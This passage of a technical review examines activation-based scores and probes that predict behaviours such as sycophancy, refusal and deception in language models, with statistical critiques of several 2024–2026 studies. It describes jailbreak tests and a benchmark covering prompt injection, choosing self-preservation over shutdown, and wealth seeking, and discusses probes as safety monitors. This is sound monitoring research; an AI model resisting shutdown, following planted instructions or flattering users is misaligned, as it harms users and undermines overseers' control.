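The neutral activations seem to add a little. When Ma and colleagues switched to Chinese instructions, the midpoints moved by up to 2.3 points and the PVNI scores by less than 0.4. But they could have tested the method directly by having the judge rate the neutral responses they had already generated and comparing the average rating with the score.

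### A random model with a steady score

Suppose Qwen had no settled level of extraversion, and under the neutral instruction it answered each question at random, half the time like the outgoing persona and half like the withdrawn one. With 20 questions and ten responses to each (invented numbers), the weight c would average 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5/√200, or 0.035. Multiplying this error by the 60.5-point gap between the anchors gives the extraversion score a standard deviation of about 2.1 points from one set of questions to the next, slightly less than the 2.75 in the table.

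A model that was mildly sociable in every response would get the same average score as the random model, about 45. PVNI can't distinguish the two because it averages the activations before projecting them onto the trait direction. Projecting each response separately would distinguish them without any extra model runs, because the 200 scores would form two groups for the random model and one for the mildly sociable one.

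Even then, the score would miss a second kind of difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Ma and colleagues concede that neutral responses may not lie on the line between the two extremes. A response that resembles neither persona, like response C in the earlier altruism example, could still get an ordinary-looking score. Ma and colleagues add that limiting the weight to the range from 0 to 1 reduces "pathological behavior" but doesn't guarantee good calibration. The limit can also make a model look more stable than it is. If a model is more agreeable by default than when told to be agreeable, its weight stays at exactly 1 however much its responses vary.

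The paper proves that trait directions behave almost linearly, but the proofs assume that trait scores change linearly with small movements along the direction. They therefore can't show whether real models meet this assumption.

### A score fixed before the first response

PVNI samples responses and then averages away most of the sampling noise, but some scores involve no sampling of the response. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people write a system prompt for their own chatbot and see a chart of its likely personality before they talk to it. The chart's scores come from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at the last token of the system prompt.

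Karny and colleagues built activation directions for eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity, from 400 responses per trait. To validate them, they had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, requesting levels of the trait from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variance in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose which layer of the network to use.

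This validation compares the score with the trait specified in the prompt, which the chatbot may not express. Like any prompt-end score, this one could at best predict the expression rate.

The score also depends on features of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent content, and that scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. They suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this can't be the whole explanation because the score uses only one token of the prompt. A more likely cause is that the direction comes from averages over responses, while the score comes from a single position, often a full stop, where activations may be quite different.

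Eighty people then designed an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits, which Karny and colleagues interpret as people misjudging their chatbots. But the study assumes that the scores are the chatbot's actual traits, so the scores could equally be wrong. One participant reported that the chart showed a low priority for honesty despite explicit instructions, and that the chatbot then presented false information. The method needs evidence like this, but this is only one anecdote. People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who didn't (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behavior.

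### A score that changes with each turn

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over each response and compared the result with what the model did next. They told three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activation for each character. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation as the default assistant minus its average over all the characters. A response with a high projection onto this axis resembles the default assistant.

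To test whether a low projection predicts later harmful responses, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 characters with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening turn with 440 different harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and counted the harmful responses. Lower projections of the opening response went with higher rates of harmful responses later, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.52. The projection therefore explains between 15 and 27% of the variance in the rate.

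Responses close to the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Far from that end, the likelihood of harmful responses depended on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful responses.

The correlation between the first response's projection and harm in the second response is calculated across different prompts. The instruction to play a demon stays in the conversation, so it can both lower the first response's projection and cause the harmful second response. The projection is therefore useful as a warning sign, but the correlation doesn't show that responses to the same prompt lead to different behavior when their projections differ. A researcher could test that by sampling ten first responses to each opening prompt and calculating the correlation within each prompt.

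Lu and colleagues also have causal evidence that the axis influences behavior. When they stopped the models' activations from falling below a typical value along it during jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of general ability. However, forcing a large change along the axis is different from observing the small differences between samples.

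| Score | Tokens used | Varies between samples? | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVNI | All response tokens, averaged over many responses | Very little, because of the averaging | Other personality scores | Correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 over five traits |
| Neural Transparency | Last token of the system prompt | No | Trait level requested in the prompt | 34 to 90% of variance explained |
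| Assistant Axis | All tokens of one response | Yes | Harmful responses in the next turn | Correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 |

Only the Assistant Axis result concerns later behavior, and it is the weakest of the three. The other two comparisons are easier to pass.

Activation scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the trait. In longer conversations, Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the projection. Requests for code or editing kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. Ten responses to one prompt share the same user message, so their scores may cluster simply because the topic is the same.

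### When the direction itself changes

All these scores rely on a trait having the same direction whenever the researcher measures it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests this by re-extracting trait directions while the model plays different personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and corresponded to differences in how steering changed behavior and how well probes worked. According to the paper, probes built on the default assistant may get worse as a model moves away from that persona, which is when a monitor is most needed.

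If a trait's direction changes between personas, the size of the change matters for a repeated-sampling test. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose the sycophancy directions in a model's default persona and a second persona have a cosine of 0.6. If the model slips into the second persona in half of its responses, scores along the default direction will show only 60% of any increase in sycophancy in those responses. The activation scores could then form two groups even though every response is equally sycophantic.

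Rewording the instructions can change a direction too. Ma and colleagues extracted each direction from several equivalent sets of instructions and found average cosines between the results of 0.92 for agreeableness, 0.87 for neuroticism and 0.79 (an angle of about 38 degrees) for extraversion. The extraversion direction had a cosine of 0.58 with the direction for assertiveness, a related trait.

Some of this disagreement is estimation noise, because two directions computed from different responses never match exactly. A researcher can measure the noise by splitting the responses for one persona in half and computing a direction from each half. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the directions for two personas have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the persona has probably changed the direction. If the two halves also reach only 0.6, the researcher needs more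 data to estimate the direction.

### Which tokens to average

The choice of tokens can reverse a result. In an invented example, an honest and a deceptive response each have 90 tokens of explanation followed by a 10-token answer.

| Response | Score on the explanation | Score on the answer | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Deceptive | 3 | 6 | 3.3 |

Averaging over all the tokens gives the honest response a higher deception score than the deceptive one, but averaging over the answer alone reverses the order. Neither choice is automatically right. Deception may show in the explanation, which the answer-only average leaves out, though the activations at the last few tokens also reflect the text before them.

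Published comparisons don't settle which tokens to read activations from. Ma and colleagues report that averaging over the response gives a stronger signal than using prompt tokens. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also average over the response, but they mention preliminary experiments in which using only the last token could make probes transfer better to new datasets. They haven't compared the options systematically.

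Response length also complicates comparisons between samples. If one response to a prompt has 50 tokens of explanation and another has 500, the same ten-token answer makes up a sixth of the first average and about a fiftieth of the second. Scores can then differ between samples that reach the same answer in the same tone.

### Directions built from many personas

If a trait direction depends on the persona, a direction built from several personas might capture what they have in common. Mahadik and Skapars tested a version of this idea on Llama 3.2 3B and ran a second test on Llama 3 8B. For deception, they used eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. For sycophancy, they used five sycophantic personas and five non-sycophantic ones. They averaged the activations for each persona and then applied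 principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

The first persona direction separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones, and the default assistant fell near the harmless group. Mahadik and Skapars then compared probes trained on only the first three directions with probes trained on the full activations, using five datasets for deception and five for sycophancy. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the persona-direction probes did better for most pairs of datasets. They sometimes did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

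This pattern makes sense if a probe on the full activations can use features specific to one dataset, such as its format. Those features improve the probe's predictions on that dataset but worsen them on others. The three persona directions leave out most of these features, along with some useful information.

The result is compatible with the finding that directions depend on the persona, but it doesn't solve that problem, because Mahadik and Skapars tested transfer between datasets, not between personas. Adding more personas didn't steadily improve the probes either. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, so "sycophancy" may cover at least two behaviors that need separate scores.

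### Checks before interpreting the spread

To interpret the spread of an activation score, researchers should keep the score for each response, because an average like PVNI's doesn't show the spread.

The spread of scores is also meaningful only relative to the gap between the reference averages for responses with and without the trait. In the earlier example of the flawed poem, the ten responses scored between 6.9 and 7.6, while the reference averages were 7.2 for sycophantic responses and 3.0 for others. The range of 0.7 is a sixth of the 4.2-point gap, so the scores are tightly clustered. If the reference averages had been 7.2 and 6.4, the same range would cover almost the whole gap and would not be evidence for or against commitment.

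Responses to one prompt may cluster tightly along the sycophancy direction because they all discuss the same poem, rather than because they flatter to a similar degree. To check this, a researcher can project the same responses onto a few hundred random directions and, for each direction, compare the spread within prompts with the spread between prompts. If responses to one prompt cluster just as tightly along most random directions, the clustering isn't specific to sycophancy.

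Next, she can recompute the scores with a direction from the other half of the data, with one extracted under a different persona, and with different tokens. For the business plan, the scores fell into two groups of five. If the same five responses stay in the upper group each time, the split doesn't depend on these choices. If responses switch groups when she averages over the last sentence instead of the whole response, she should look at the scores token by token before calling the model undecided.

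Finally, the score has to predict differences in later behavior among responses to the same prompt. She can ask the same follow-up question in each of the ten conversations, such as whether the user should invest their savings in the plan, and sample several replies to each. If higher-scoring responses lead to worse advice, the differences between scores matter for behavior. She can then check whether the judge's ratings of the same ten responses predict the advice equally well.

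## Predicting from activations how often a reasoning model will show a behaviour

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues ran each prompt repeatedly and estimated the probability of a behavior after every sentence of each response's chain of thought. They then trained probes to predict that probability from the model's activations. No other study discussed so far combines repeated samples and activation scores this closely. The probes usually identify the more likely outcome, but they aren't accurate enough to distinguish prompts on which the model is committed to an outcome from those on which it only leans toward one.

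### Ten responses to each prompt

Kortukov and colleagues tested four open models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and QwQ-32B. They ran each model at a temperature of 1 on 100 prompts for each of six behaviours, each with a yes/no outcome.

| Behavior | Prompt | What counts as the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | A choice between a small reward now and a larger one later | Choosing the immediate reward |
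| Wealth seeking | A choice between personal gain and an alternative, such as helping others | Choosing the gain |
| Survival instinct | A choice about being shut down or staying in use | Choosing self-preservation |
| Refusal | A harmful request | Complying, according to a judge model |
| Prompt injection | A task with an extra instruction planted in its data | Including a string that shows the model followed the extra instruction |
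| Sycophancy | A Reddit post by someone whom most readers considered in the wrong | Telling the user they weren't in the wrong |

Of the six behaviors, only refusal needs a judge model, so noisy judging can affect only that one. A program finds the other outcomes by searching for an answer letter, a planted string or a verdict. The paper is inconsistent about sycophancy, because the caption of one example counts a verdict against the user as sycophantic. If the data contained the same reversal, every sycophancy rate p would become 1 − p, but the share of undecided prompts and the size of the prediction errors would not change.

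Kortukov and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt and counted a prompt as uncertain unless all the outcomes agreed. Between 23% and 88% of prompts were uncertain, depending on the model and behaviour. For the DeepSeek model, more than half of the prompts were uncertain for each of the six behaviours.

Like Larsen's flip rates, these figures depend on the number of samples. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the probability of a mixed result for a true rate q and r attempts:

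1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

The middle column below shows the formula's results for ten attempts. The last column shows the results if the rule allowed one exception in ten.

| True rate | Called uncertain if outcomes are not unanimous | Called uncertain if at least two outcomes differ from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 26% |
| 0.80 | 89% | 62% |
| 0.70 | 97% | 85% |
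| 0.50 | 99.8% | 98% |

The unanimity rule rarely labels an undecided prompt certain, since a prompt with a rate of 0.7 gets that label only about 3% of the time. But it often labels prompts with a rate of 0.95 uncertain, although a model that shows a trait in 19 out of 20 responses is committed for most purposes. The "uncertain" label therefore covers both near-certain prompts and prompts with a rate near 0.5. The lenient rule labels fewer near-certain prompts uncertain, but it labels 15% of prompts with a rate of 0.7 certain. Reporting the counts avoids having to choose a rule and keeps nine out of ten distinct from five out of ten.

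These errors matter more at the low end of the published range. Up to 40% of strongly one-sided prompts can give a mixed result, so a model could show 23% mixed results without having any prompts with rates between 0.05 and 0.95. For a model to show 88%, about 80% or more of its prompts must have rates between those values.

According to Kortukov and colleagues, when all ten generations from a prompt have the same outcome, the model has effectively decided before it starts to reason, and its chain of thought can be viewed as rationalization. Ten matching outcomes are not enough to support this, because a model that multiplies 17 by 24 in its chain of thought may answer 408 every time and still be unable to find the answer without the working.

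### A rate after every sentence

On an uncertain prompt, something in the response must settle the outcome. To trace this, Kortukov and colleagues split ten responses to each prompt into sentences. They cut each response off after every sentence in turn and had the model finish it ten times. The share of continuations that show the behavior is the estimated rate at that point. (The appendix gives 30 continuations instead of ten for the DeepSeek model.)

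In one example, the DeepSeek model complied with a harmful request in 70% of continuations when the first sentence of its reasoning started with "Okay, so I need to", but in 40% when it started with "Alright, so I need to". Kortukov and colleagues think this shows that small differences in wording can have large effects.

The strength of the evidence that the two openings have different true rates depends on the number of continuations. With ten per opening, the counts would be 7 and 4, and a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time even if the true rates were the same. With 30 per opening, the counts would be 21 and 12, and a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time. The appendix therefore makes the example fairly convincing, though less so if the researchers picked it from many pairs for its contrast. The quoted sentences also continue after "Okay" and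 "Alright", so the difference may not come from those words.

Changes from one sentence to the next need the same caution. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 200 continuations from the same DeepSeek model after every sentence of its responses to multiple-choice questions. They found that much of the fluctuation in small samples was sampling noise, which shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations. If the true rate is 0.5 after each of two neighboring sentences, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.22 with ten continuations each, 0.13 with 30 and 0.05 with 200. With ten, a shift of 20 percentage points is therefore weak evidence that the sentence in between changed the rate.

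### Training a probe to predict the rate

Resampling after every sentence takes too many runs to be practical on a deployed model, so Kortukov and colleagues asked whether activations contain the same information.

A score taken at the end of a sentence, like one taken at the end of the prompt, can at best predict how often the behaviour will occur, and these probes learn to predict that rate. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) instead trains probes on activations from the prompt and chain of thought, with the response's actual behaviour as the label. A probe can also learn rates from single outcomes, but each label is noisier.

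Kortukov and colleagues recorded activations at the end of every sentence, in both the chain of thought and the final answer, from one layer of each model. For each behavior, they trained a linear probe on 100 prompts and tested it on 100 others. They used two measures of performance:

- The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted rate and the rate estimated by resampling.
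- Binarized accuracy is the share of predictions that fall on the same side of 0.5 as the estimated rate.

If the probe predicts 0.6 where the estimated rate is 0.9, the absolute error is 0.3, but the prediction counts as accurate.

The predictions were off by about 0.2 to 0.3 on average for the three multiple-choice behaviors (myopic reward, wealth seeking and survival instinct). The error was usually between 0.1 and 0.2 for refusal, prompt injection and sycophancy, where the models wrote free answers. Binarized accuracy ranged from 64% to 91%, with refusal the highest, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 model-behavior combinations. More complex probes, with one hidden layer, did only slightly better.

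In all 24 combinations, the linear probes had a lower mean absolute error than random guessing or always predicting the dataset's average rate. Binarized accuracy is harder to interpret because some behaviors are rare. For example, GPT-OSS chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its ordinary responses. If the estimated rates have a similar average, at most about 15% of them can be above 0.5. Always predicting "no" would then be right at least about 85% of the time, so an accuracy above 70% would be little evidence that a probe works for this behavior.

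### Reading the prompt instead of the response

A probe can predict the rate of a behavior better than the dataset average does without distinguishing between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the rate is 0.9 throughout every response to half the prompts and 0.1 throughout every response to the rest. The dataset average of 0.5 is always off by 0.4. A probe that identifies only the kind of prompt has an error of zero, but it gives no information about which responses to a given prompt will show the behavior.

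*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that activations at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything, were often enough to predict its behaviour. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from before the response to predict how often a model would solve competition mathematics problems. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the success rates of two small Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for a predictor that used only the words of the question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's correlation fell from 0.58 when the model reasoned little to 0.40 when it reasoned a lot.

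The fall in correlation might mean that longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided at the start. But Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS's success rates from only five samples per problem. If the true rates move closer together as the model solves more problems, the same sampling noise will lower the correlation further. It would still be useful to add the study's word-based comparison to Kortukov and colleagues' test, because it shows how much of a prediction could come from the question's wording.

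Comparing responses to the same prompt is a stricter test. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reproduced a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens of a response whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. The probe's AUC was 0.849 across problems, but its average AUC within each of 22 problems with 256 responses each was 0.496, which is chance, so it had mostly learned which problems were hard. A probe designed for comparisons within problems did slightly better from about the 32nd token, but its AUC peaked at 0.556.

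Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a similar result for AI agents on programming tasks, using ten attempts per task. Within tasks, their activation probes had average AUCs of 0.509 and 0.513 for the two models they tested. They could rule out a strong early signal but not a weak one. Other features of the runs became more informative later.

Neither result directly contradicts Kortukov and colleagues, whose probes also cover late sentences and predict behaviors other than correctness. Their existing data allow the within-prompt comparison. For each prompt, a researcher could compare the ten responses at the same sentence number and check whether those with higher predicted rates also have higher estimated rates. A positive result early in the reasoning would be much stronger evidence than the dataset-wide error.

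### Refusals that seem settled at the first token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) seems to contradict the high rates of indecision. The study examined refusal in four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe on activations at the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the model would refuse, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.95 when harmful and harmless prompts were scored separately. The text of the first token was a much weaker predictor.

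This test used one response per prompt, so every comparison is between different prompts. A high AUC is therefore possible even if the model isn't committed on any prompt, as in the earlier example with rates of 80% and 20%.

In another experiment in the same study, Ri and colleagues did use repeated samples. They generated eight chains of thought per prompt, cut each at several points and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured the remaining indecision as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1 and a unanimous outcome scores 0. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the chain of thought, and they conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

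Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two teams summarize their samples. If a model refuses 95% of the time on every prompt, it looks settled by Ri and colleagues' measure, which is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.19. Under Kortukov and colleagues' rule, the same model would count as uncertain on 40% of prompts. The two teams also start measuring at different points. A model may be undecided when it receives the prompt and nearly committed a few sentences later, as the example with the two openings suggests.

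### Features that detect and features that predict

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish detection features in activations, which respond to a behavior already in the text, from prediction features, which indicate that the behavior is likely to follow. Most trait directions discussed earlier are detection features because they come from the average activations of finished responses.

To test whether the two kinds of feature differ, Kortukov and colleagues trained a second linear probe of the same design only on activations from the final answers, where the behavior is already visible. They compared it with the original probe, which was trained on all sentences, in the early, middle and late parts of the chain of thought and in the final answer. For every behavior, the answer-only probe was clearly worse at predicting the outcome from the chain of thought. The gap narrowed in the last third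 of the reasoning and almost disappeared in the final answer.

This result is a good reason to test an ordinary trait direction before using it as an early warning. It is weaker evidence for Kortukov and colleagues' conclusion that models represent future behavior separately, because the answer-only probe had two other disadvantages.

The probe never saw a chain of thought in training. Reasoning text differs from a final answer in style, length and position, and a probe can fail on unfamiliar text even when the relevant feature is present. Nearly all its training labels were probably also close to 0 or 1, since the behaviour is mostly settled by the final answer, so the probe may have learned to make extreme predictions. If it predicts 0.95 where the rate is 0.6, its error is 0.35 even though it correctly predicts that the behaviour is more likely than not. Binarized accuracy, which the paper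 also reports, is mostly unaffected by such extreme predictions.

As a further control, a researcher could train a probe only on early reasoning sentences and test it on late reasoning and final answers. If this probe also fails on text from other stages, the answer-only probe may have failed because of the change in text. If it works well on both, the case for a separate prediction feature is stronger.

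### Steering as a test of the probes

Kortukov and colleagues also used the predictions to control what the models wrote. At each step, the model generated ten candidate sentences, a probe scored them, and the program kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted rate of the behaviour. With the DeepSeek model, keeping the highest-scoring sentences raised the share of myopic choices from 46% to 89%, and keeping the lowest-scoring ones reduced it to 5%. The observed rate moved in the intended direction for every model and behaviour, although some changes were within sampling error. For instance, GPT-OSS's rate of wealth seeking fell only from 7.7% to 6.3%.

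The large shifts in behavior show that the probe scores contain information about the response itself. All ten candidates follow the same prompt and the same earlier sentences, so a probe that reacted only to the prompt would score them nearly equally, and choosing between them by score would hardly change the behavior.

These results don't show that this information is about what the model will write later, because the program also chose sentences in the final answer, where a probe can detect which candidate already contains the desired verdict. Scoring candidates only during the first third of the reasoning, then letting the model finish on its own, would separate prediction from detection. Repeating the experiment with the answer-only probe would show how much detection alone can achieve.

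### Why the errors are too large to identify commitment

To identify a committed prompt, a probe has to distinguish a rate of about 0.95 from one of about 0.7. That gap of 0.25 is roughly the size of the average error on the multiple-choice behaviors, so a predicted rate of 0.95 there is compatible with a model that makes the other choice in three responses out of ten. Errors on the other behaviors are smaller, at 0.1 to 0.2, but still too large to reliably separate 0.95 from 0.8.

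Some of the error comes from noise in the labels. With ten continuations, the estimated rate differs from the true rate by 0.12 on average when the true rate is 0.5, and by 0.06 when it is 0.95. Even a perfect probe would appear to make errors of this size. For free answers, label noise could account for much of the reported error. It accounts for less on the multiple-choice behaviors. If both kinds of error are independent and roughly normal, removing label noise of 0.12 from an error of 0.25 leaves about 0.22.

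Real samples provide another yardstick. At a true rate of 0.5, an estimate from two or three continuations is also off by 0.25 on average. At a true rate of 0.95, a single continuation, treated as a prediction of 0 or 1, is off by only about 0.10. A probe with an error of 0.2 to 0.3 is therefore worth no more than a few continuations, and less than one where the model is nearly committed. Its advantage is that it gives an answer before the response is finished. (The published errors are averages over all sentences, so the probes may do better or worse at these particular rates.)

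Each behavior also needs its own probe, trained on resampled responses for that behavior. A probe that predicts verdicts on Reddit posts may not predict whether a model will praise a flawed business plan, though both count as sycophancy. Mahadik and Skapars' probes transferred poorly between groups of sycophancy datasets. Kortukov and colleagues tested each probe on new prompts from the dataset they had trained it on.

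A more flexible predictor may reduce the error. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) trained a copy of a reasoning model to read one finished response and predict how often the original model would give the same answer again. The labels came from ten runs per prompt. On mathematical, factual and logical questions, the trained copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. Its forecasts got worse when the researchers removed the reasoning. They also got worse when the researchers trained only the added prediction layers, so a small probe on unchanged activations may miss information that further training can extract.

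Levy and colleagues predicted agreement between answers, which is close to the quantity needed to test for commitment. For a yes/no trait, the equivalent target would be the share of other runs with the same outcome. Averaged over responses, this share is 0.91 when the trait appears in 95% of a prompt's runs, 0.58 when it appears in 70%, and 0.5 when it appears in half. To replace repeated samples with such a forecast, a researcher would still have to show that it separates 0.91 from 0.58 on held-out prompts.

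## Finding the point in a response where the outcome is fixed

The outcome of a response can be open when the model receives the prompt and become fixed halfway through the response. As Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, two runs of the same prompt can first differ only when the software selects a token. After that, the runs continue different texts, and each text may almost always lead to one particular outcome.

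In the earlier example, a model praised a flawed business plan in half of its responses. Suppose that two sentences into one response, the next token is "strong" with a probability of 0.6 or "risky" with a probability of 0.4. Suppose also that the model flatters the user in 90% of continuations after "strong" and 10% after "risky". The flattery rate just before this token is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. In general, the rate before a token is the average of the rates after each possible token, weighted by the token probabilities.

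For a randomly sampled response, the expected change in the rate at each token is therefore zero, even though the rate must end at 0 or 1. When the changes are squared and added up, the cross terms average to zero, as they did in the variance formula earlier. If p is the rate at the prompt, this leaves

expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p)

At a rate of 0.5, the squared changes sum to 0.25 on average. A single jump from 0.5 to 1 would account for all of it, but so would 100 changes of 0.05, so an undecided prompt doesn't guarantee a sudden turning point. Each jump of more than 0.3 adds at least 0.09, so a response contains fewer than three of them on average. At a rate of 0.95, there is at most about one such jump for every two responses.

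### Forking Paths Analysis

To find these jumps, a researcher has to resample from points within the response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Forking Paths Analysis, which does this at every token.

1. The model writes one response by greedy decoding, called the base path. The researcher records the most probable alternatives at each token.
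2. At each position, the researcher takes every candidate token with a probability of at least 5%, adds it to the text before that position, and has the model finish the response 30 times.
3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. The answers are combined into an outcome distribution for each position, weighted by the probability of the token that led to them, as in the "strong" and "risky" example.
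5. A statistical model looks for change points, where the outcome distribution suddenly moves away from its starting values. It reports one only if the odds in favor of at least one change point exceed 9 to 1.

The 5% cutoff makes the method unsuitable for rare behavior. If a model turns deceitful only after a token with a probability of 2%, the analysis never samples continuations from that token. The paper also describes weighting each continuation by its own probability. Taken literally, this would give likely continuations too much weight, because random sampling already produces them more often.

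Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, now an old model, on seven tasks with about 30 questions each in most cases.

| Task | Questions with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 30% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% |
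| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking coin flips | 0% |

When the method found no change point, the model was usually confident in one answer throughout. With 30 questions, a share of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 49%, so the differences between most of these tasks could be due to chance.

In one HotpotQA example, the model had to identify an actress by her birth date. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the base path named Mia Sara instead. From that point, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Confidence in an answer rose from about 40% at the first token to about 100% at the last. A test at temperature zero would have given Mia Sara every time, although random samples from the prompt most often gave Robin Tunney.

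Some forks occurred at less obvious tokens. In one math problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

Some of the smaller forks may be sampling noise, but a few sharp ones remained when Bigelow and colleagues drew 1,000 continuations per token for two questions in their 2026 follow-up. The rates became smooth almost everywhere else. This is good evidence that a single token can settle an answer, at least for these two questions.

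### Steering before and after the choice

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, compared these forks with the model's activations. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. To find questions on which its answers varied, they sampled ten responses to each candidate question and kept the questions for which the most common answer appeared four to six times. Their steering experiment covers four of these questions.

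In the main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must calculate the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. In the base path, the model calculated the cost correctly, but the outcome distribution shifted sharply when it wrote "loss" at token 114, and the response ended with a 3% loss.

Zur and colleagues then tried to steer the model towards the correct answer. They built a steering direction from 500 responses that ended with this answer and 500 that didn't, applied it from a chosen token onward and sampled ten continuations. They measured success as the increase in the share of correct answers compared with no steering.

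Steering was fairly successful before token 114, but its success fell to nearly zero at that token. Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated with the unsteered probability of the correct answer at 0.57, both on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is uncertain.

These correlations don't measure uncertainty directly. A model that gives the correct answer 95% of the time has a higher probability of that answer than a model that gives it half the time, but is less uncertain. Uncertainty and the probability of the correct answer fall together here mainly because the correct answer went from plausible to almost impossible. Neighboring tokens also share nearly all their preceding text, so a couple of hundred tokens from one response provide far less evidence than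 the same number of independent observations. The correlation may reflect little more than one drop in each response.

Steering that starts later also acts on fewer tokens. This could explain a gradual decline in its effect, but not an abrupt drop at the same token as the fork. The main example is therefore convincing evidence that steering could change this answer before the word "loss" but not after it. Four questions, all selected for their uncertainty, can't show how often this happens.

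### A second model reads the same text

Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's activations at each token. They used ten algebra questions, including the book example. The probes could succeed just from the content of the text, so as a control the researchers ran Llama's responses through Gemma 2 2B, another small model, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Llama's outcomes.

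They measured errors with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

loss = Σ oₖ ln(oₖ / qₖ)

Here oₖ is the estimated probability of answer k and qₖ is the probe's prediction.

| Prediction based on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all answers | 1.53 |
| The most common answer | 0.85 |
| Gemma's activations | 0.19 |
| Llama's activations | 0.11 |

If Llama were evenly split between two answers, predicting 78% for one of them would give a loss of 0.19, and predicting 72% would give a loss of 0.11. Probes on Gemma's activations improve on always predicting the most common answer by almost 90% as much as probes on Llama's do. Most of the information the probes use is therefore available to another model that reads the text.

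The remaining difference suggests that Llama's activations contain information about Llama's own behavior that Gemma's don't. This would have to be information about how Llama tends to continue such a text, rather than a hidden choice specific to one run, because the text so far determines Llama's activations, apart from rounding. Another explanation is that Llama, the larger of the two models, represents algebra in a way that linear probes can use more easily.

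Reversing the roles would distinguish these explanations. Gemma would write the responses, and probes on both models' activations would predict Gemma's outcomes. If each model's activations predict its own outcomes best, they probably contain information about that model's own tendencies. If Llama's activations predict both models' outcomes best, they may just capture more information about the text, whichever model wrote it.

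The probe test has other limits besides its ten questions. Zur and colleagues held out tokens rather than whole responses, so a probe could do well on a held-out token by learning from its neighbors. Most tokens also seem to have been easy cases. With five possible answers, assigning them equal probabilities gives a loss of at most ln 5, or 1.61, and only when the model is certain. The observed loss of 1.53 is close to that maximum, which suggests that the outcome was already nearly settled at most tokens. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how well the probes work near a fork, where a researcher would most want to use them.

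### Where responses turn deceptive

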